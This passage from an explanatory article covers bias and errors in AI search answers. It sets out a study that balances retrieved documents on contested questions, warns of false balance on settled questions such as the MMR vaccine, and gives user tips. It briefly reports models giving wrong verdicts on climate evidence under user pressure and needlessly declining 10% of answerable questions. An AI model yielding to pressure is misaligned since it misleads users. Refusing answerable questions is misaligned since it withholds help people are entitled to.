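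Such a collection is also expensive, because people have to write and update it, and it doesn't cover claims that are only hours old. Whoever chooses the sources also influences the answers. In the Stanford study, nearly 99% of the sources that the search models cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the mix leaned to the political left, even without PolitiFact. The study doesn't establish whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the range of reliable sites online. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but newer models would also benefit from being given a professional's verdict.

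### Balancing the retrieved documents

When most of the documents that a search returns favour one side of a contested question, the answer tends to favour that side too, even if every document is accurate. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested a remedy that works between the search and the model:

1. A small classifier labels each of the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral.
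2. A program picks the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If it runs short of a kind, it looks further down the results, as far as the 50th.
3. An added instruction asks the model to give the strongest evidence on each side equal weight and to reflect any genuine disagreement.

The researchers tested this on 210 controversial questions, using document collections with extra material on one side. Another model judged whether each answer supported the proposition (+1), opposed it (−1) or was neutral (0). These are the averages for the most lopsided collections, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the answers:

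| | Extra supporting documents | Extra opposing documents |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Balancing the documents accounted for most of the improvement, because an instruction can't supply arguments missing from the input. The classifier increased answer time by about 1.5% on a graphics processor and 16% on an ordinary one. With ordinary collections, the remedy raised a model judge's rating for coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed its ratings for accuracy. Strong answers for and against cancel out, so an average near 0 doesn't mean that each answer was balanced.

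On a settled question, the same steps could create false balance. Suppose a search on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism returns 18 pages that reject the link and two that assert it. The program would give the model two of each. If none of the top 20 results asserted the link, the program would search further down for one that did. The model would then get an even split of pages, even though the evidence isn't evenly split, and an instruction to weigh both sides equally. A model that has learned in training that the question is settled might still answer correctly, but Yang and colleagues tested only controversial questions.

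A product should sort questions by type before it balances the documents it uses. A fixed number of documents per side suits questions on which people disagree about values. For settled questions, it is better to select documents by reliability, starting with recent reviews of the whole field. Questions on which the evidence is disputed fall in between, because two documents per side can still overstate the weaker side.

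### What a user can do

People who only type questions can't change a model's training or its search rules, but they can borrow some of these remedies. Researchers have tested several steps, or something close to them:

- **Allow "I don't know".** In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had an instruction to abstain when the evidence was missing. Neither made up an answer on a 50-question test, but both needlessly declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are old.
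- **Ask twice, in separate conversations.** Kalai and colleagues' test of Gemini 3 Pro supports treating a disagreement between the two answers as a warning. Two matching answers can still both be wrong.
- **Leave your own opinion out.** Models gave far more wrong verdicts on climate evidence when the user pushed for one, so a neutral question is safer.
- **Switch on search for anything recent.** The news study supports this strongly. Adding the date is sensible too, but that study did not measure its separate effect.
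- **Ask the model to weigh both sides, on contested questions only.** In Yang and colleagues' test, the instruction alone helped a little. Pasting in a good source from the neglected side should help more.

Asking models to be accurate is an unreliable way to reduce errors, since the request made most models overgeneralise more when summarising science. Relying on a chatbot to check headlines also carries a risk. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), as evidence that inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can make people worse at judging news.

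The causes of these errors suggest other steps, but the experiments above did not test them as instructions to an assistant. A user can ask who made a claim, what limits the source put on it, which view the evidence supports, and how recent the information is. The model can get these answers wrong too, so for anything important the user should open the cited page and check the speaker, the qualifiers and the date.
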